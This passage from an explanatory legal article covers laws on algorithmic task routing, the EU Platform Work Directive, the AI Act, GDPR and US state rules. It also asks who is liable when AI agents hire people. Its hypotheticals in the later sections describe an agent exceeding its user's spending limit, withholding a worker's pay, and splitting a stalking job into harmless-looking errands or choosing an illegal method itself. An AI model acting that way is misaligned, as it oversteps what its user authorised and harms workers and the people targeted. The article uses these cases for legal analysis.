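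One rule bars companies from using these systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their health, which could cause problems for well-meant routers. The fatigue-aware router described earlier is probably allowed because it only counts the tasks a person has done, but a version that detected tiredness from a worker's voice or typing probably wouldn't be. A router that learned how much each worker enjoys different tasks might also break the rule, even if it used the information to give people more pleasant work.

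### Few countries are ready

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

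On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act swiftly and fully, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but that doesn't help workers much in the meantime, because someone in a country without the necessary law generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

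Workers have won cases under older laws. In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against the food-delivery company Deliveroo because its software gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how it used automated decisions and profiling to allocate rides. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Bologna case is the closest to routing because it concerned who got the work.

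### When task allocation is high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest everyday duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For employment, these include AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A router that sends all fraud complaints to whoever is free seems to fall outside this category. One that sends them to a particular specialist because of her 90% success rate is probably high-risk, since it uses her past behaviour. If this reading is right, the duties would apply to the learned routers that researchers recommend but not to a simple topic rule. Triage systems for emergency patients are high-risk under a separate entry.

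From 2 December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system must tell workers before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them. Until they begin, courts are unlikely to decide what counts as allocating tasks by individual behaviour.

The GDPR already applies, but its Article 22 is an awkward fit for routing because it covers only decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Missing one ticket is hardly a significant effect, but a freelancer who gets no work from the router for a month might well meet that threshold.

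In the United States, the rules vary by state. From 1 January 2027, regulations from California's privacy agency will cover businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions about workers, expressly including the assignment of work. Workers will get notice and can ask how the software reached a decision. They will usually be able to opt out too, but a business needn't offer that for software it uses only to assign work or set pay, if the software works as intended and doesn't discriminate.

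Illinois takes a narrower approach. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline or the terms of employment, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. A router could break this law by giving all the better-paid tickets to younger staff, but not by giving everyone equally dull work.

### Does a task given to an AI count?

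All these rules were written for decisions between people, such as when Uber's software gives a ride to one driver instead of another. They are much less clear about the support desk's router, which withholds work from all the human workers when it gives 825 of 1,000 tickets to the AI.

Read literally, the Platform Work Directive could cover routing work to an AI. It includes automated decisions that significantly affect workers' access to assignments or their earnings, whether or not another person gets the work. If the AI took the order-status tickets, a worker paid by the ticket would earn 44% less per hour, which is surely significant. The duty to inform workers is broader, since it extends to every category of automated decision that affects them "in any manner".

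A company could answer that sorting a ticket by type is a decision about the ticket, not about any worker. This argument is strongest against individual rights, because a freelancer who asked why she didn't get ticket 614 would learn only that all order-status tickets go to the AI. It is weaker against collective rights. The directive requires companies to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated decision systems, and an AI that takes most of the work looks like a substantial change.

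The AI Act probably doesn't cover a fixed rule such as "order status goes to the AI", because the rule uses nobody's personal traits. A learned router is different if it compares the AI's expected accuracy with each worker's, because the same calculation then decides both whether a person gets the task and which person gets it. It would be odd if a worker could ask about losing a ticket to a colleague but not about losing it to the AI because of the same accuracy score. California's rules raise a similar question, and no court has answered it under any of these laws.

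Even a full right to an explanation wouldn't give anyone their work back, because none of these laws requires a platform to keep tasks for people when an AI is cheaper. A union could try to negotiate a minimum share of tasks for people, and a consultation would at least give it the chance to ask for one.

### When an AI agent does the hiring

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to arrange a house move, and the agent hires a woman through a marketplace to collect the keys. She does the job, but the agent refuses to pay because her photograph of the keys is blurred. She can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, argues that the law hasn't settled who the other party to her contract is. It lists the agent's developer, the company that owns the account and the marketplace as possibilities.

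American law partly answers this question. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Nearly every state has also adopted a uniform law under which a person and an electronic agent can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the agent's actions. So if the man gave his agent the task and a way to pay, he is probably the other party to the contract and owes the fee.

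Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent goes beyond what its user wanted. For example, a user might set a limit of $50 for collecting keys, but the agent might offer $500 or hire five people for the job. The E-SIGN Act does not define when an action is attributable to someone. A court might hold the user to any offer that looked genuine to the worker, since the user chose the agent and the worker could not have known its instructions. It might also excuse the user from an obvious mistake, such as an offer of $50,000. No court appears to have decided a dispute between a worker and the user of a modern AI agent.

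A worker may find it harder to identify the person behind an agent than to sue them. The worker might see only the agent's name, so the marketplace is the natural place to record who is behind each agent. It could also hold the fee before work starts, which would settle most payment disputes without a lawsuit.

Suppose she slips on broken steps while collecting the keys. If she is someone's employee, workers' compensation or a similar scheme would normally cover her. If she is an independent contractor, she would usually have to show that someone was negligent, possibly the building's owner, or the man if his agent had read a warning about the steps and failed to pass it on.

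JURIST's commentary argues that very exact instructions strengthen the case for employment because they leave the worker little freedom. But courts disagree about the status of gig workers even when the company is well known. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. Someone who runs a single errand for a stranger's software seems to have a weaker case than a full-time Uber driver.

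In the EU, the Platform Work Directive presumes employment when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Once someone counts as an employee, national law must clearly identify who has the employer's duties. Identifying the employer is difficult even in food delivery, as the title *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) suggests. Bronowicka and Kocher support a call by the Bundesrat, the German parliament's upper house, to make delivery platforms employ their riders directly rather than through subcontractors. An AI agent would add another intermediary to the subcontracting chain.

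The new product liability rules might give an injured worker a simpler way to claim compensation. They cover anyone hurt by a defective product, whether or not they bought it. If an agent sent someone up a ladder in a storm because its software ignored weather warnings, the worker could argue that the software was defective and claim against its developer without proving negligence. This argument is untested, and it wouldn't help with an ordinary accident that no software could have predicted.

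Responsibility is hardest to assign when the harm is a crime. In JURIST's example, someone tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent splits the job into harmless-looking errands. One worker notes when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address and a third records which car is parked outside. No worker knows enough to be guilty of anything, although the victim is most likely to notice the one taking photographs. If the user wanted to stalk the victim, the user is the obvious person to prosecute, and using an agent shouldn't be a defence. But if the user gave the agent an innocent goal and the agent itself chose an illegal method, perhaps nobody has the intent or knowledge that most crimes require.
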